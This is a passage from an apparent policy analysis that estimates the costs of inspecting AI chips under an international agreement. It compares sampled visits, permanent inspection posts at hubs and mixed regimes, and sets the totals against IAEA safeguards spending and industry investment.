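| 500 sites, 450 visits a month | 216 | 60 | 329 | 2,000 chips | 90% | 1 month |
| 5,000 sites, 45 visits a month | 22 | 100 | 136 | 50,000 chips | 90% | 1 month |
| 5,000 sites, each visited once a year | 200 | 100 | 350 | 200 chips | Nearly 100% | 1 year |
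| 5,000 sites, 4,500 visits a month | 2,160 | 100 | 2,700 | 200 chips | 90% | 1 month |
| 5,000 sites, one permanent post each | 25,000 | 100 | 10,100 | 200 chips | High, no formula | Hours to days |

The probabilities concern missing chips only, and they assume perfect recognition and no borrowing between sites.

Giving inspectors a 90 percent chance of noticing 50,000 missing chips within a month would cost a total of $80 million for 20 hubs, $95 million for 500 sites and $136 million for 5,000. Inspection therefore costs only 1.7 times as much for 250 times as many sites. Equipment accounts for about $40 million of the $56 million difference, because the number of visits hardly increases once there are more than a few hundred sites.

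Permanent posts raise the cost for the 20 hubs from $80 million to $230 million. The extra $150 million makes detection much faster and lets inspectors question operators about declared jobs while the jobs are still running. If inspectors only had to count chips once a month, there would be little reason to pay for permanent posts.

Visiting each of the 5,000 sites once a year costs more than twice as much as the monthly sample, and a cheater could still wait until inspectors had visited 250 sites and then empty those. Choosing each visit at random from all 5,000 sites prevents this with the same 200 inspectors. At 5,000 visits a year, inspectors make 45 visits in a little over three days, enough for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of 250 empty sites. However, about 37 percent of the sites get no visit in a given year.

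Whether assurance at every site is worth paying for depends on the agreement's limit on training runs. At the speed assumed earlier, 200 chips would need about two months for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP and 16 years for one of 10²⁶. If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, losing the chips of one small site is a real danger. If it is 10²⁶ FLOP, the inspectorate would spend an extra $2.6 billion a year to find thefts that could hardly lead to a violation unless the thief combined chips from many sites.

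### Which assumption matters most

Starting from the monthly sample at 5,000 sites, one can change a single assumption at a time:

| Change | Visits a month | Total, $ million a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 136 |
| Detection probability of 99% instead of 90% | 89 | 161 |
| Each visit takes eight field days instead of four | 45 | 162 |
| Equipment at each site costs twice as much | 45 | 186 |
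| A round every week instead of every month | 195 | 222 |
| Enclosures cost $200 per chip instead of $50 | 45 | 286 |
| Goal quantity of 1,000 chips instead of 50,000 | 1,845 | 1,173 |

The goal quantity matters by far the most. It also determines whether the number of sites is important:

| 90% detection within a month | 20 hubs | 500 sites | 5,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 missing chips | $80 million | $95 million | $136 million |
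| 1,000 missing chips | $82 million | $329 million | $1,173 million |

The smaller goal quantity (the smallest number of missing chips that matters) adds hardly any cost at the hubs. Inspectors have to visit all 20 each month instead of 18 and check about 114 random chips at each, because a hub missing 1,000 of its 50,000 chips has lost 2 percent. At 5,000 sites, a cheater has to empty only five, and inspectors have to visit more than a third of all sites every month to find one of them. With the smaller goal quantity, 5,000 sites therefore cost 14 times as much as 20 hubs, compared with 1.7 times with the larger one.

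Much of this cost depends on the price of a visit. If a visit cost $8,200 instead of $48,000, finding 1,000 missing chips would cost $72 million at 20 hubs, $114 million at 500 sites and $292 million at 5,000 sites. Checking 5,000 sites would still cost about four times as much as checking 20 hubs. Inspection rounds every 12 days, about as long as 1,000 chips would take to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, would require about 56,000 visits a year at 5,000 sites and cost $2.8 billion a year at $48,000 per visit.

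For hubs with permanent posts, the number of staff affects the total cost more than the goal quantity does. If the team grows with the number of chips, as in the earlier hub example, a hub of 50,000 chips needs about 31 people instead of 20, and the total rises from $230 million to about $318 million. At $0.8 million per person, the upper end of the Votkinsk range, 400 residents would bring the total to $390 million. Doubling the number of cameras and other instruments would add only $10 million.

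A goal quantity set as a percentage of all chips also becomes less strict as the stock grows. Five percent of 40 million H100-equivalents is 2 million, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 14 hours. An inspectorate that kept its goal at 5 percent would need no more visits as the industry grew, but the losses it might miss would become much more dangerous. If it kept the goal at 50,000 instead, the stock would contain 2.6 times as many goal quantities after a year of growth at the recent rate. Monthly visits would grow almost as fast if the new chips went into new small sites, but would hardly grow if they went into existing hubs.

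### Residents at hubs and samples elsewhere

Take the earlier example in which half of the one million chips are in 10 hubs and half are in 1,000 small sites. Permanent teams at the hubs take 200 people, and the 22 random visits a month that the small sites need take another 11 inspectors. If a small site costs $10,000 a year to equip, the total is:

| Mixed regime, one million chips | $ million a year |
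|---|---|
| Residents at 10 hubs | 80 |
| Visits to 1,000 small sites | 13 |
| Equipment at the sites | 15 |
| Enclosures | 50 |
| Central services | 10 |
| Total | 168 |

The residents cost six times as much as the visits, even though both groups of sites hold the same number of chips. It is therefore easier to save money at the hubs, for instance by closing a gate, than at the small sites by cutting the sample.

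Applying the mixed regime worldwide requires a guess about the chips that aren't on Epoch AI's list. Suppose that 100 very large hubs hold 18 million H100-equivalents, about as many as the list covers. Another 400 hubs hold 16 million, or 40,000 each, and 3,000 small sites hold the remaining 6 million, or 2,000 each. The goal quantity is again 50,000.

Newer chips each do the work of several H100s, so the number of chips is smaller than the number of H100-equivalents. For instance, Epoch AI estimates that the roughly 800,000 Google chips that the manufacturer Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 equaled 2 million H100s. If the average chip equals two, the world has 20 million to enclose. The inspectorate could keep residents at all 500 hubs, or keep them only at the 100 largest and sample the other 400:

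| 40 million H100-equivalents, $ million a year | Residents at all 500 hubs | Residents at 100 hubs only |
|---|---|---|
| 100 largest hubs | 800 | 800 |
| 400 other hubs | 3,200 | 158 |
| 3,000 small sites, 263 visits a month | 151 | 151 |
| Equipment at the sites | 310 | 310 |
| Enclosures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Central services | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 5,471 | 2,429 |
| Inspectors | 10,126 | 2,258 |

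Sampling the 400 medium-sized hubs takes 274 visits a month and saves about $3 billion a year. With either arrangement, the inspectorate has at least a 90 percent chance each month of noticing 50,000 missing H100-equivalents if the cheater takes them only from medium-sized hubs or only from small sites. Taking them from one medium-sized hub and five small sites would reduce the chance under sampling to about 80 percent. The main drawback of sampling is that nobody is at the 400 hubs between visits. A hub of 40,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours without moving a chip, so sampling requires either instruments that can reveal such a run or connections slow enough to prevent it.

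Which sites are small enough to go without close monitoring also depends on how well developers can train across distant data centers. Scher and Thiergart expect anyone cheating on an international agreement to spread a training run over several sites, and they mention that sites of about 5,000 chips could contribute. Staffing even one permanent inspection post at each of the 3,000 small sites would take 15,000 more people and cost $6 billion a year, more than everything else in the table combined.

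The estimate for the 100 largest hubs is probably too low, because they average 180,000 H100-equivalents and some have several fenced areas. With 47 people at each hub instead of 20, the number the earlier example gave for 100,000 chips, the hubs would cost another $1.1 billion a year. Two more gate posts per hub would add $0.4 billion.

These totals do not include the cost of searching for undeclared sites. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, which would be 6 to 32 goal quantities.

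### Compared with nuclear inspections and AI spending

In 2023, the IAEA spent about $205 million on safeguards, including voluntary contributions. The cheapest regimes for one million chips would cost less than that, and permanent posts at 20 hubs would cost slightly more. Covering the whole world with the mixed regime would cost 12 times the IAEA's spending with residents at 100 hubs, and 27 times with residents at 500.

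A worldwide chip inspectorate would also need about 8 times as many inspectors as the IAEA has for the cheaper arrangement and 37 times as many for the more expensive one. Governments could decide on a $5 billion budget within a year, but finding and training 10,000 inspectors would probably take much longer.

These amounts are small compared with what companies spend on AI data centers. The market research firm IDC, which Chip Briefing cites, puts worldwide investment in AI infrastructure at $318 billion in 2025 and expects it to exceed $1 trillion by 2029. The worldwide mixed regime would have cost 0.8 to 1.7 percent of the 2025 figure. The same regime would cost 0.2 to 0.5 percent of $1 trillion, although more chips would need inspection by then.

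The comparison is very different for individual sites. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, including the chips. At 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt, that is about $35,000 per H100-equivalent. The table uses this price for three sizes of site.

| Site | Cost to build | Permanent staff | Staff cost per year | Staff cost as a share of building cost |
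|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 chips | $1.7 billion | 20 | $8 million | 0.5% |
| 2,000 chips | $69 million | 5 | $2 million | 3% |
| 200 chips | $6.9 million | 5 | $2 million | 29% |

Over five years of operation, permanent inspectors at the site with 200 chips would cost more than the site cost to build. Occasional visits are affordable, since one every two years at the IAEA-based price averages $24,000 a year, or about 0.3 percent of the cost to build the site.

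The industry could pay for inspections through a fee on chips. The worldwide mixed regime would cost about $60 a year per H100-equivalent with residents at 100 hubs, or about $140 with residents at 500, if the cost were spread over 40 million H100-equivalents. A uniform fee would make the owners of large hubs subsidize the more expensive supervision of small sites. Charging each site its own costs would encourage owners to move their chips into hubs, but it would also give the owners of small sites a financial reason not to declare them.
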